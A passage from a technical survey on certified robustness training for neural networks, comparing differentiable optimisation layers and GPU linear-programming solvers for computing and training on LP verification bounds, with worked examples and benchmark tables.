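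The first penalty is the real network's margin at the worst input under the relaxation, $x - \epsilon\,\text{sign}(\hat g^{(0)})$, minus the bound. In the original example network, this input is (1, 1, 1), where the real margin is 3 and the bound is 1, so the penalty is 2. The penalty is never smaller than the gap between the true minimum margin and the bound, so the bound is exact if the penalty is zero.

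The second penalty compares individual neurons at the same input. The sloping side of the triangle touches the ReLU only at $l$ and $u$. If the bound uses that side for a neuron, the neuron's penalty is the distance from its real pre-activation to the nearer of those two points. If the bound uses the lower line, the neuron's penalty is the distance to zero. The final penalty is the average over the unstable neurons. In the example both pre-activations are 3 and both upper limits are 5, so this penalty is also 2. It can reach zero while neurons remain unstable, so it doesn't work only by making them stable. Zhu and colleagues found it more effective than the first penalty.

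They added the penalties to Wong and Kolter's method and to the first stage of CROWN-IBP. The table gives error rates in per cent.

| Data set and radius | Network and method | Certified error, without → with | Standard error, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Two layers of 100, Wong and Kolter | 14.85 → 13.32 | 3.65 → 4.73 |
| MNIST, 0.1 | Small convolutional, Wong and Kolter | 4.47 → 3.65 | 1.19 → 1.09 |
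| MNIST, 0.3 | Two layers of 100, Wong and Kolter | 61.39 → 56.05 | 33.16 → 26.10 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Large convolutional, CROWN-IBP | 7.01 → 6.64 | 1.88 → 1.76 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Large convolutional, projections | 45.78 → 45.19 | 29.42 → 29.76 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Large convolutional, CROWN-IBP | 66.94 → 66.64 | 54.02 → 53.78 |

For the networks with two layers of 100 neurons, the penalties cut the certified error by a relative 10.3% at a radius of 0.1 and 8.7% at 0.3. Salman and colleagues had cut it by 5.9% and 10.0% on networks of the same size by replacing the fast bound with LP-ALL at test time. The comparison is rough because the starting networks differed, but it suggests that changing the weights to suit a fast bound can reduce certified error about as much as solving every linear program exactly. On CIFAR-10 the gains were much smaller, at 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points for these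 large networks.

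## How has the backward pass through a solver been made cheaper?

Certified training avoided the solver, while newer optimisation layers kept it and reduced the work of differentiating through it. In cvxpylayers, the backward pass can take longer than solving the program. A loss built from LP bounds needs no adjoint solve, so most of these savings matter only for losses that depend on the solution itself, such as the worst-case input. Some of the new software also uses less memory or speeds up the forward pass, which helps with any loss.

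### Dropping the inactive constraints

OptNet's adjoint system has a row for every inequality, although many inequalities have slack at the solution. The row for inequality $i$ is

$$G_i \bar v + (Gv - h)_i\,\bar\lambda_i = 0.$$

If the inequality has slack, its multiplier $\lambda_i$ is zero. The unknown $\bar\lambda_i$ enters the other equations and the gradients only through the product $\lambda_i\bar\lambda_i$, so we can delete the row without changing any gradient. If the inequality is tight and has a positive multiplier, the row becomes $G_i\bar v = 0$. Write $G_{\mathcal A}$ for the tight rows and $\bar\mu$ for the products $\lambda_i\bar\lambda_i$. What remains is

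$$
\begin{bmatrix} Q & E^\top & G_{\mathcal A}^\top \\ E & 0 & 0 \\ G_{\mathcal A} & 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}
\begin{bmatrix} \bar v \\ \bar\nu \\ \bar\mu \end{bmatrix}
= \begin{bmatrix} \partial\ell/\partial v \\ 0 \\ 0 \end{bmatrix}.
$$

This matrix is smaller and symmetric. It also contains no slacks or multipliers, whose near-zero values can make the full matrix badly conditioned. The gradient formulas stay the same, except that $\bar\mu$ replaces $D(\lambda)\bar\lambda$ and the deleted rows get zeros.

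The final verification LP for two hidden layers of 100 neurons shows how much this saves. With every neuron unstable, its full KKT matrix has order 3,552. At a non-degenerate vertex, only 1,184 constraints are tight, one for each variable. These are the 200 equations and 984 inequalities, so the reduced system has order 2,368. Because $Q = 0$, the system then splits. If $B$ is the square matrix of tight constraints, the lower rows force $\bar v = 0$, and the top row becomes

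$$B^\top \begin{bmatrix} \bar\nu \\ \bar\mu \end{bmatrix} = \frac{\partial\ell}{\partial v},$$

with 1,184 unknowns. Factorising a dense matrix of a third the order takes about 1/27 of the arithmetic.

Two layers for quadratic programs, BPQP (2024) by Pan and colleagues and dQP by Magoon and colleagues, use this reduction. According to Xu and Teng, dQP also separates the backward pass from the solver, so users can choose any quadratic-programming solver for the forward pass. Both layers return gradients for the matrices of the standard-form program, where the network's hidden weights appear in a verification LP.

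Xu and Teng prove that the full and reduced systems give the same derivatives. For a linear program, their proof assumes that the solution is a non-degenerate vertex where every tight inequality has a positive multiplier. A verification LP can easily violate this assumption. Suppose the worst-case input found by the LP also drives a first-layer neuron to its upper bound $u$. The sloping side of the triangle meets the line $a = z$ there, so both constraints on $a$ are tight, and the limits on the pixels already determine $z$. This leaves more tight constraints than variables, so the reduced matrix is singular.

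The value gradient can still be well defined in such cases. If the margin of the example network is changed to $9 - \text{ReLU}(z_1)$, the LP bound is 4, at $x = (1, 1, -1)$, where $z_1$ equals its upper bound of 5. The multiplier on $a \ge z$ can be any $t$ between 0 and 1, and the multiplier on the sloping side is then $1 + t$. The direct channel contributes $-\tfrac{1-t}{2}(1,1,-1)$ to the gradient for the weights, and the channel through $u$ contributes $-\tfrac{1+t}{2}(1,1,-1)$, so the total is $-(1,1,-1)$ for every $t$.

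The reduction also requires deciding which constraints are tight, using a solution that is only approximate. If the tolerance is too small, the software may discard a tight constraint. If the tolerance is too large, the software may keep constraints that are only nearly tight, which can make the reduced matrix singular.

### What DiffAPQP gained

Xu and Teng implemented the reduction in a Python package, DiffAPQP. Users write a problem in CVXPY and choose either a layer that returns the solution or a value-function layer, which returns only the optimal value and so needs no adjoint solve.

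They tested both layers on power-system planning. A neural network forecasts demand, solar output and wind output for a standard 118-node test grid, and a quadratic program with 8,952 variables, 4,488 equations and 19,536 inequalities plans 24 hours of generation. They used the two losses described earlier. One is the final operating cost, which requires the gradient of the solution, and the other compares optimal costs, which requires only the value gradient. The table gives minutes per training epoch on up to 32 processor cores, with both packages using the same solver.

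| Loss | Solver | Whole epoch, cvxpylayers → DiffAPQP | Speed-up | Backward pass, cvxpylayers → DiffAPQP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost | SCS | 87.4 → 38.4 | 2.27 | 26.9 → 6.2 |
| Operating cost | Clarabel | 38.7 → 10.8 | 3.58 | 28.3 → 5.5 |
| Optimal cost | SCS | 38.2 → 10.5 | 3.62 | 5.1 → 0.05 |
| Optimal cost | Clarabel | 10.7 → 2.5 | 4.38 | 5.6 → 0.10 |

With DiffAPQP's fastest solver for each loss, the speed-ups over cvxpylayers with Clarabel rise to 3.91 and 6.39, but these figures partly reflect the change of solver. The final operating costs differed by at most 0.2%, so the faster gradients didn't noticeably change what the network learned.

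Dropping constraints accounts for less than half of the reduction in backward-pass time on the operating-cost loss. With Clarabel, DiffAPQP's full KKT system cut the backward pass from 28.3 to 12.8 minutes, because it differentiates the quadratic program directly instead of first converting it to a cone program. The reduced system, which drops constraints, took 5.5 minutes. Some of that further reduction comes from MINRES, an iterative method for symmetric systems that is more efficient than the LSQR method used on the full matrix.

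The value-function layer almost eliminates the backward pass, but an epoch still takes 2.5 minutes, 1.7 of them spent solving the training programs. On random quadratic and linear programs, the layer's backward pass was 13.9 times as fast as the reduced system's, but the forward and backward passes together were only 1.5 times as fast. Without the adjoint solve, only a faster forward pass can reduce the time much further.

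### Linear programs and memory

The random tests included linear programs (LPs) with 700 variables, 400 equations and 1,000 inequalities, solved in batches of 32. The table shows the peak memory increase in gigabytes for dense LPs.

| Layer | SCS | Clarabel |
|---|---|---|
| cvxpylayers | about 38 | about 38 |
| DiffAPQP, full KKT system | 8.2 | 10.9 |
| DiffAPQP, reduced KKT system | 7.2 | 9.3 |
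| DiffAPQP, value function | 5.9 | 8.1 |

DiffAPQP used 72% to 84% less memory than cvxpylayers. Most of this saving appears even with the full KKT system, so that part doesn't come from avoiding the adjoint solve. Xu and Teng attribute it to keeping the original program instead of a larger cone-program representation and the data needed to differentiate it. The figures support this, since cvxpylayers used about 1.2 GB per program, while a dense KKT matrix of this size takes only 35 MB.

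On LPs with 10% non-zero entries, cvxpylayers used only 4.0 to 4.2 GB and DiffAPQP used 1.2 to 2.1 GB. Verification LPs are closer to this sparse case. In the example with two layers of 100 neurons, only about 3% of the constraint matrix entries are non-zero.

The speed-up on LPs depended heavily on the solver. Using the reduced system, DiffAPQP was 8.4 times as fast as cvxpylayers with SCS but only 1.7 times as fast with Clarabel. Fifteen LP runs failed without a small quadratic term in the objective. When Xu and Teng added this term, all the runs succeeded, but SCS took 1.8 to 8.3 times as long. As discussed earlier, a smoothed value needs a correction before it can serve as a robustness bound.

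They also compared gradient directions with those from cvxpylayers, using cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction. For the right-hand sides of the LPs, agreement was nearly perfect. For the objective, similarity fell as low as 0.46, and all three DiffAPQP layers gave effectively the same figure for a given solver. This is probably because some of these LPs have several optimal solutions, each of which is a valid gradient for the objective. On dense random quadratic programs, similarity for the right-hand sides fell below 0.5 with the full KKT system but stayed above 0.99 with the reduced system.

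### Why DiffAPQP can't train the hidden weights

DiffAPQP requires the parameters to appear affinely, and only in the linear objective and the right-hand sides. In a verification LP, this covers the last layer's weights, the biases, the image and the intercepts of the triangles' sloping sides. The hidden weights and the slopes appear in the constraint matrix, so DiffAPQP can't return their gradients. For an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, the hidden weights make up 88,400 of the 89,610 parameters.

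The missing value gradients are easy to add because they are the products $\nu v^\top$ and $\lambda v^\top$ of vectors that the solver already returns. With fixed matrices, a solver such as OSQP can factorise its main matrix once and reuse the factorisation throughout training, which made its forward pass 4.4 times as fast in the random tests. This saving is harder to keep in certified training, where every weight update changes the matrix.

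At the next epoch, the solver could still start from each image's previous solution. In the random tests, warm starting alone made SCS 1.8 times as fast but made almost no difference to OSQP. A verification LP changes in more places between epochs than these test programs did, so its old solution may be a worse starting point.

### Differentiating a fixed point

SCS and OSQP are operator-splitting solvers, which take many simple steps instead of a few expensive ones. For a quadratic program, one version of the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM) repeatedly solves a linear system with the matrix

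$$K = \begin{bmatrix} Q + \rho\, G^\top G & E^\top \\ E & 0 \end{bmatrix},$$

where $\rho$ is a step size. After each solve, it clips the constraint values to their limits $h$ and updates the multipliers. Only the right-hand side of the system changes between iterations, so one factorisation of $K$ is enough.

Let $q$ collect the quantities that an iteration updates, and let $T$ be the iteration itself. At the solution, another iteration changes nothing, so $q = T(q, \theta)$. Differentiating this fixed-point equation gives

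$$\delta q = \frac{\partial T}{\partial q}\,\delta q + \frac{\partial T}{\partial\theta}\,\delta\theta.$$

The ADMM layer that Butler and Kwon published in 2023 uses implicit differentiation of this kind. One way to solve the corresponding adjoint equation is to start from $p = 0$ and repeat

$$p \leftarrow \Big(\frac{\partial T}{\partial q}\Big)^{\!\top} p + \frac{\partial\ell}{\partial q}.$$

Each repetition can reuse the factorisation of $K$ from the forward pass. Unlike unrolling, this procedure needs only the final iterate, so its memory use doesn't grow with the number of solver steps.

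Alt-Diff, published in the same year by Sun and colleagues, carries derivatives along with the solver. After each ADMM update, it differentiates that update, so the solution and its derivative converge together. Take the linear program that minimises $-v$ subject to $v \le h$, with $\rho = 1$. Close to the solution, the iteration is

$$v \leftarrow \zeta - u + 1, \qquad \zeta \leftarrow h, \qquad u \leftarrow u + v - \zeta,$$

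where $\zeta$ is the clipped constraint value and $u$ is the multiplier. If we differentiate each step with respect to $h$, starting from zero, the successive estimates of $\partial v/\partial h$ are 0, 2, 1 and 1. The true derivative is 1.

Both approaches can in principle handle linear programs and parameters in the constraint matrix, but they are poorly suited to certified training. Each weight update requires factorising $K$ again, and the triangles differ between images, so the programs in a batch can't share one factorisation. Alt-Diff also has difficulty with many parameters. For the network above, the derivatives of 1,184 variables with respect to 88,400 hidden weights would take about 105 million numbers per program. Neither approach helps with the value gradient, which needs no derivative of the iteration.

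### Replacing the adjoint solve with a second optimisation

A layer can also obtain the solution's gradient from two value gradients. Add a small multiple $\kappa$ of the training loss to the program's objective, and let $V(\theta, \kappa)$ be the new optimal value. By the envelope theorem, the derivative of $V$ with respect to $\kappa$ at $\kappa = 0$ is $\ell(v^*(\theta))$, the loss at the original solution. Differentiating this with respect to $\theta$ and exchanging the order of differentiation gives

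$$\frac{d\,\ell(v^*(\theta))}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial^2 V}{\partial\kappa\,\partial\theta} \approx \frac{1}{\kappa}\left(\frac{\partial V}{\partial\theta}\bigg|_{\kappa} - \frac{\partial V}{\partial\theta}\bigg|_{0}\right).$$

Each term on the right-hand side is the gradient of an optimal value, so by the envelope theorem it can be computed from a solution and its multipliers. In the backward pass, the layer solves a second optimisation problem instead of an adjoint system.

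The perturbation could change which constraints are tight, which would make the estimate wrong. To prevent this, Zhao, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *A Fully First-Order Layer for Differentiable Optimization*, turn the tight constraints into linear equations in the second problem and add the original constraints to its objective, with their multipliers held fixed. The second problem then has no inequalities, and the estimate's error is proportional to $\kappa$.

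The method can be applied to the two-variable problem used to illustrate OptNet, which minimises $\tfrac12(v_1^2 + v_2^2) - 3v_1 - v_2$ subject to $v_1 \le 1$, with loss $v_1 + v_2$. The original solution is (1, 1). The perturbed problem requires $v_1 = 1$. Its solution is $(1, 1 - \kappa)$, and the multiplier on the new equality constraint is $-\kappa$. Dividing the change in the solution by $\kappa$ gives $(0, -1)$, the gradient with respect to $c$. Dividing minus the multiplier by $\kappa$ gives 1, the gradient with respect to the limit. Both gradients agree with the adjoint solve.

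Zhao and colleagues' method needs only first derivatives of the loss, the objective and the constraints, so it avoids large KKT matrices. It can use any solver for the original problem, and it allows parameters in the constraint matrix. They report that it computes much faster than existing layers and converges similarly.

However, their theory requires a strongly convex objective, which a linear program doesn't have. At a non-degenerate LP vertex, turning the tight constraints into equations leaves only one feasible point, so the solution of the second problem is fixed and all the information is in its multipliers. Finding these multipliers requires solving the same $B^\top$ system as the reduced adjoint solve, so the method saves no computation. It is also unnecessary for a bound-based loss, which needs only one value gradient, not the difference between two.

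### Convergence guarantees

The same paper proves that, when training with such a layer, estimating the gradient with error at most $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ evaluations of first derivatives. An earlier method by Kornowski and colleagues, which handled inequalities with penalty terms, needed on the order of $1/\varepsilon$. For an error of one in a million, $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ is about 14 and $1/\varepsilon$ is a million, though the constants in the two results may differ.

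The guarantee for the whole training run has to allow for kinks, because the solution's derivative can jump when a different set of constraints becomes tight. At a kink, the ordinary gradient may not exist, and nearby gradients may all be large even if the kink is a minimum, as with $|x|$, whose slope is 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero. The theorem therefore uses Goldstein stationarity, under which a point is $(r, \varepsilon)$-stationary if some weighted average of the gradients within distance $r$ has length at most $\varepsilon$. The minimum of $|x|$ meets this definition because the slopes on its two sides average to zero.

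Zhao and colleagues prove that, with linear inequality constraints, training reaches such a point after at most about $r^{-1}\varepsilon^{-3}$ evaluations, ignoring logarithmic factors. This matches the best known rate for functions that are neither smooth nor convex. They prove the same rate for general convex constraints under additional assumptions.

The theorem assumes that the layer's objective is strongly convex, that the gradients of the tight constraints are linearly independent at every parameter value, and that the algorithm correctly identifies the tight constraints. The paper also gives a weaker guarantee without the last assumption. A verification LP isn't strongly convex. Adding a quadratic term makes it strongly convex, but the gradients of the tight constraints can still be linearly dependent, as they are when a neuron reaches its upper bound. The theorem therefore doesn't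 guarantee convergence for training on LP bounds. Even where it applies, the network at a stationary point may have poor certified accuracy.

### Avoiding the matrix and moving to the GPU

The original cvxpylayers computed its derivatives on the CPU, so a network on a GPU had to send data to the CPU and back at every training step. *Differentiating Through a Quadratic Cone Program* (Healey, Nobel and Boyd, 2025) addressed this with diffqcp, a library that can run the backward pass on a GPU. diffqcp also extends the cone-program derivative to programs with quadratic objectives, so a quadratic objective no longer has to be turned into a cone constraint.

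Like the original cvxpylayers, diffqcp never builds the derivative matrix, and it solves the adjoint system with LSMR, an iterative least-squares method. It processes cones of the same size together, which makes good use of a GPU when a program contains many of them. For the constraint matrix, it computes only the gradient entries that can be non-zero.

In the paper's example, each training iteration took 44.2 seconds with the GPU solver CuClarabel and diffqcp, compared with 96.9 seconds for the older CPU software, a speed-up of 2.19 times. The two setups differ in solver, hardware and the form of the objective, so the comparison doesn't isolate the gain from the new backward pass. Handling quadratic objectives directly wouldn't help with a linear program. The iterative solve can also take many steps if the system is badly conditioned.

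*CuClarabel* (2024) describes a GPU version of the interior-point solver Clarabel. *GPU-accelerated Quadratic Conic Solvers* outlines how to combine it with derivatives of quadratic cone programs to make a complete GPU layer. cvxpylayers 1.0 implements this idea, and according to CVXPY's documentation, data can stay on the GPU with the CuClarabel backend. In version 1.2, CVXPY recommends another backend, Moreau, for the best performance on both CPU and GPU. Moreau has its own licence terms, and CuClarabel remains the open-source alternative.

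For certified training, the most useful feature of the current cvxpylayers may be that it can return dual variables with the solution. Differentiating the Lagrangian, as described earlier, then gives the value gradient without calling the layer's backward pass.

### SPO-GPU

*Sequential Portfolio Optimizer (SPO-CPU and SPO-GPU)* combines the solver and its backward pass in one program. It targets portfolio problems, where the same optimisation problem is solved repeatedly with new data. SPO-GPU analyses the pattern of non-zero entries once and reuses the result in later solves. It also factorises the adjoint matrix with a sparse GPU solver instead of an iterative method.

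SPO removes the scale variable that makes the matrix in cvxpylayers singular, and solves

$$
\begin{bmatrix} Q & -A^\top \\ \Pi' A & I - \Pi' \end{bmatrix}
\begin{bmatrix} g_1 \\ g_2 \end{bmatrix}
= -\begin{bmatrix} \partial\ell/\partial v \\ 0 \end{bmatrix}.
$$

For a linear program, $\Pi'$ is a diagonal matrix with ones for the equations and the inequalities with positive multipliers, and zeros for the other inequalities. A zero makes the corresponding entry of $g_2$ zero, and a one requires $g_1$ to satisfy the tight constraint. The resulting system is, apart from the signs, the reduced KKT system with the trivial rows left in. Keeping these rows makes the matrix larger, but gives it the same dimensions for every program in a batch.

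The SPO developers compared their layers with cvxpylayers 1.2.0 running Clarabel on one CPU thread. The table gives the time for a forward and backward pass after setup.

| Problem | cvxpylayers | SPO-GPU | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic program, 1,000 assets | 474 ms | 16.0 ms | 30 |
| Second-order cone program, 1,000 assets | 594 ms | 36.0 ms | 17 |
| Quadratic program, 5,000 assets | 3.55 s | 25.8 ms | 137 |
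| Second-order cone program, 5,000 assets | 5.12 s | 50.6 ms | 101 |

On the larger quadratic program, SPO-GPU's backward pass takes 1.03 milliseconds. Most of the speed-up over cvxpylayers comes from changes that also work on a CPU. SPO-CPU was 23 to 26 times as fast as cvxpylayers on the problems with 5,000 assets, mainly because it avoids repeated canonicalisation and the slow adjoint solve. Moving to the GPU gave a further factor of about four to six. The comparison doesn't include the GPU backends of cvxpylayers.

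SPO-GPU is less suitable for large batches of verification LPs. It can solve several programs with the same pattern together, but for batches of up to 16, a simple loop over separate solvers was 1% to 12% faster. The loop took 260 milliseconds for a batch of 16 quadratic programs with 1,000 assets, or about 16 milliseconds each. At that speed, the 1,152 final LPs for 128 ten-class images would take 18 seconds per weight update, not counting any LPs for the hidden neurons. The paper doesn't time any linear programs, so verification LPs may be faster or slower.

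SPO-GPU returns gradients for the constraint matrix, but it can't yet update that matrix entirely on the GPU, so new network weights would have to pass through the CPU. Its gradient checks are also less convincing for matrices. In a test with 5,000 assets, gradients for the linear objective pointed in the right direction and had errors of 3% to 5%. On a small quadratic program, only 9 of the 20 tested entries of the gradient for the matrix $Q$ were within 1% of the finite-difference estimate.

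### Which methods suit verification LPs

The last column of the table concerns training that uses only the optimal value.

| Method | Linear programs | Batches | Parameters in the constraint matrix | Benefit for the value gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced KKT system (BPQP, dQP) | Valid at a non-degenerate vertex | One adjoint system per program | Yes | None |
| DiffAPQP | Yes, though some solvers fail without a quadratic term | In parallel on CPU cores | No | Its value-function layer has no adjoint solve |
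| ADMM layer, Alt-Diff | Yes in principle | Can share a factorisation only if the matrices are the same | Yes in principle, but Alt-Diff would need too much memory | None |
| First-order layer | Outside its theory | A second optimisation per program | Yes | None |
| diffqcp | Yes | Groups equal-sized cones within a program | Yes | None |
| cvxpylayers 1.2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Returns the dual variables, and can solve on a GPU |
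| SPO-GPU | Accepts them, but no timings | No speed-up for batches of up to 16 | Yes, but updates pass through the CPU | Only a faster forward pass |

cvxpylayers 1.2 is the most convenient starting point for a loss built from LP bounds because it accepts weights in the constraint matrix and returns the dual variables. DiffAPQP's value-function layer would be a good alternative if it also handled matrix parameters.

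## Can a GPU solve enough linear programs for training, and do approximate solutions still certify?

With the value gradient, solving the linear programs takes nearly all the training time. The solving times given earlier for verification LPs come from Gurobi and ECOS, which run on CPUs. First-order methods, a newer family of solvers, run well on GPUs. They are slow to reach high accuracy, but a bound can be valid long before the solver has converged.

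### The primal-dual hybrid gradient method

As before, let $A$ stack the equations on the inequalities, let $b$ hold their right-hand sides and let $\eta$ hold their multipliers. Suppose that each variable also has a lower and an upper limit, so that $v$ lies in a box. Solving the program then means finding a saddle point of the Lagrangian $c^\top v + \eta^\top(Av - b)$, where $v$ minimises it within the box and $\eta$ maximises it with non-negative multipliers on the inequalities. The primal-dual hybrid gradient method (PDHG) takes a small step on each in turn:

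$$
\begin{aligned}
v^+ &= \Pi_{\text{box}}\big(v - \tau_v\,(c + A^\top \eta)\big), \\
\eta^+ &= \Pi_{+}\big(\eta + \tau_\eta\,(A(2v^+ - v) - b)\big).
\end{aligned}
$$

$\Pi_{\text{box}}$ clips each variable to its limits, and $\Pi_+$ sets negative multipliers on inequalities to zero. The point $2v^+ - v$ extrapolates the step from $v$ to $v^+$, which keeps the iterates from circling the solution forever. The method converges if $\tau_v \tau_\eta \|A\|^2 < 1$, where $\|A\|$ is the largest singular value of $A$.

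Each iteration needs one product with $A$, one with $A^\top$ and some clipping. An interior-point method factorises a matrix at every iteration, and the simplex method makes many pivots, each of which depends on the last. Lu and Yang (2025), in *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions*, compared GPUs with CPUs on matrices from 383 linear programs. For sparse matrix-vector products, the GPU's advantage grew in proportion to problem size. The advantage was much smaller for Cholesky factorisation, which interior-point methods use, and there was little or none for the LDL factorisation used in some operator-splitting solvers.

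Avoiding factorisation also helps during training, because every weight update changes $A$. PDHG needs only a few matrix-vector products to re-estimate $\|A\|$ before it can use the new matrix.

### PDLP, cuPDLPx and H-PDLP

Plain PDHG converges too slowly for most practical uses. PDLP, a solver introduced in 2021, made it practical by adding several techniques:

- **Presolve and rescaling** simplify the program and even out the sizes of its coefficients.
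- **Adaptive step sizes** replace the single cautious step that the theory prescribes.
- **A primal weight** balances the step for $v$ against the step for $\eta$.
- **Restarts** begin the method again from an average of recent iterates once it has made enough progress.

cuPDLPx, which Lu, Peng and Yang (2025), in *cuPDLPx*, wrote for GPUs, replaces the averaging with a Halpern iteration. If $q = (v, \eta)$ and $T$ is one PDHG step, it computes

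$$q_{k+1} = \frac{k+1}{k+2}\,\big(2T(q_k) - q_k\big) + \frac{1}{k+2}\,q_0.$$

The first term takes a PDHG step of double length, and the second pulls the result towards the starting point $q_0$, which changes at each restart. With this update and other improvements to the algorithm and its GPU code, version 0.4.0 was 7 to 11.5 times as fast as its predecessor cuPDLP.jl on two standard benchmarks.

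Lu and Tang (2026) apply the same kind of iteration to the homogeneous self-dual embedding described earlier in *H-PDLP*. The table gives their average solving times in seconds, without presolve, at two relative tolerances. The GPU solvers ran on an H100 and the CPU solvers on 16 cores. MIPLIB is a public library of integer programs, used here without the integer restrictions. Mittelmann's benchmark contains 49 large linear programs.

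| Solver | MIPLIB, $10^{-4}$ | MIPLIB, $10^{-8}$ | Mittelmann, $10^{-4}$ | Mittelmann, $10^{-8}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H-PDLP (GPU) | 1.9 | 5.6 | 10.7 | 39.0 |
| cuPDLPx (GPU) | 2.3 | 6.3 | 11.9 | 38.5 |
| MOSEK interior-point (CPU) | – | 10.1 | – | 203 |
| Gurobi interior-point (CPU) | – | 13.8 | – | 90.7 |

A failed run counts as the full time limit, so Gurobi's 21 failures on the 383 MIPLIB programs raise its average. The GPU solvers take about three to four times as long at the tighter tolerance. H-PDLP's main advantage, detecting infeasible programs, doesn't help with verification LPs, and its iterations take 1.3 to 1.4 times as long as cuPDLPx's.

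### Many small programs that share a matrix

These benchmarks measure one large program at a time, but certified training requires solving many small ones. The final LP for a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons has only about 90,000 non-zero coefficients, too few to use a modern GPU's full capacity.

Many of the programs have the same constraints. For one image, the nine final programs differ only in their objectives, and so do all the programs that bound the neurons of one hidden layer. A solver can store the iterates of programs that share constraints as the columns of a matrix and multiply them all by $A$ at once. Baicev, Park and colleagues (2026) explain in *GPU-Accelerated Algorithm Hedging for Linear and Quadratic Programming* that the GPU then reads $A$ from memory once for the whole batch. For programs with up to about 100,000 non-zeros, they found that an iteration on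 16 columns took little longer than one on a single column.

Programs for different images share the network's weights but not the slopes of their triangles, so their matrices differ slightly. A purpose-built solver could apply the weights to every column and then multiply by each image's slopes, neuron by neuron. General batched solvers don't exploit this structure. Baicev and colleagues' solver requires identical matrices. *B3-PWL* (Guan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) allows entirely different ones by cutting each matrix into small tiles and packing the non-zero tiles together.

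PDHG doesn't need to store $A$ if it can compute the two products some other way. For a convolutional layer, the product with the weights is an ordinary convolution, and the product with their transpose is the transposed convolution that backpropagation already uses. A layer with 4×4 kernels that maps 16 channels of 14×14 values to 32 channels of 7×7 values has 8,192 weights. As a sparse matrix, it would have about 400,000 non-zeros, because every kernel appears at 49 positions. *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (2020) describes a first-order verification solver that avoids storing matrices in this way, though for semidefinite programs. cuPDLPx and the batched solvers take explicit sparse matrices, so they would need new code to compute the products with convolutions.

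### The batched solver of January 2026

In *Batched First-Order Methods for Parallel LP Solving in MIP*, Blin, Gualandi and colleagues (2026) built BatchLP, which runs the Halpern version of PDHG on many linear programs that share one matrix. They point out that existing batched solvers for optimisation layers mostly rely on generic vectorisation and copy the data for every program. In their timing test, the matrix products took the same time for 32 to 512 columns, and longer for more.

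Blin and colleagues tested BatchLP on bound tightening, which minimises and maximises each variable over the same constraints. They used 20 integer programs from neural-network verification, each with about 1,000 to 1,900 variables. BatchLP on a B200 GPU took 14.8 seconds per problem on average, while Gurobi's dual simplex method took 379.7 seconds solving the linear programs one after another. The average speed-up was 25.7 times. They note that 26 processor cores could match this by sharing the work perfectly, although in their other tests extra cores sped up simplex much less than that.

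BatchLP hit its limit of 100,000 iterations on every problem and left about 6% of the programs unsolved. Solving the programs tightened the ranges of only 59 to 168 variables per problem, partly because Gurobi's presolve had already tightened many of them.

Each problem required about 3,000 programs, so BatchLP took about 4.9 milliseconds per program. At that speed, the 1,152 final programs for a batch of 128 ten-class images would take 5.6 seconds per weight update, or 44 minutes per pass over MNIST. With the hidden-layer programs included, each update would take 2.2 minutes and each pass 17 hours. A small network could train on the final programs alone, but solving the hidden-layer programs too, to this accuracy, would take too long for most purposes.

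The solver spends most of this time making the solution more accurate. An iteration on a whole problem took about 0.15 milliseconds on average, so 1,000 iterations would take about 0.15 seconds instead of 14.8. Stopping that early is acceptable only if the unfinished solution still gives a valid bound. Blin and colleagues handle the inaccuracy by requiring a small dual error and subtracting a safety margin proportional to the solver's tolerance, but neither step proves that the margin is large enough.

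### A valid bound from any multipliers

When every variable has finite limits, a valid bound doesn't require an accurate solution. Take any $\eta$ whose inequality multipliers are non-negative. At a feasible $v$, the equations hold exactly and no inequality has a positive residual, so

$$c^\top v \;\ge\; c^\top v + \eta^\top(Av - b).$$

The smallest value of the right-hand side over the whole box is therefore a lower bound on the program's optimal value. The right-hand side is linear in $v$, so each variable goes to one of its limits, depending on the sign of its coefficient:

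$$D(\eta) = -b^\top\eta + \sum_j \min\big(r_j\,\underline v_j,\; r_j\,\overline v_j\big), \qquad r = c + A^\top\eta.$$

Evaluating this formula takes one product with $A^\top$. The dual program in the first section treated every limit as an ordinary constraint and required $r = 0$, which an unfinished solve rarely satisfies exactly. Here a non-zero $r$ only loosens the bound. In a verification LP, the perturbation box limits the pixels and the pre-activation bounds limit every hidden value, so the formula always applies.

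The example network shows how the bound develops. At its optimum only the sloping sides of the triangles matter, so we can drop $a \ge z$, eliminate the $z$'s, and keep the limits $-1 \le x_i \le 1$ and $0 \le a_i \le 5$. If both sloping sides have the multiplier $\lambda$, then

$$D(\lambda) = 9 - 5\lambda - 3\lambda + 10\min(\lambda - 1,\, 0).$$

The term $5\lambda$ comes from the right-hand sides, $3\lambda$ from the inputs and the last term from the activations. With $\lambda = 0$ the bound is −1, the same as IBP's, and with $\lambda = 1$ it is 1, the LP bound. Starting PDHG from zero with both step sizes equal to ½ gives the following.

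| Iterations | $\lambda$ | Valid bound $D(\lambda)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 5 | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| 11 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 14 | 1.14 | −0.12 |
| 18 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

Ten iterations are enough to certify the input. The bound then falls as the multiplier overshoots, so the solver should keep the best value found so far. Leaving out the last term of $D$ would be unsafe, because the result after ten iterations would be 2.47, well above the LP bound.

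Neumaier and Shcherbina's *Safe bounds in linear and mixed-integer linear programming* used this kind of correction to protect integer-programming solvers from rounding errors. Keil's *Verified Linear Programming* presents a more general formula by Jansson (2004) that gives the same bound when all the limits are finite. The limits need to be reasonably tight, because each error in $r$ is multiplied by the width of a variable's range. In the network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, errors of $10^{-4}$ in the coefficients of all 400 hidden values could lower the bound by 0.4 if each range had a width of 10. *Analyzing the numerical correctness of branch-and-bound decisions for mixed-integer programming* (2024) points out that the bound can be minus infinity if a variable has no limit.

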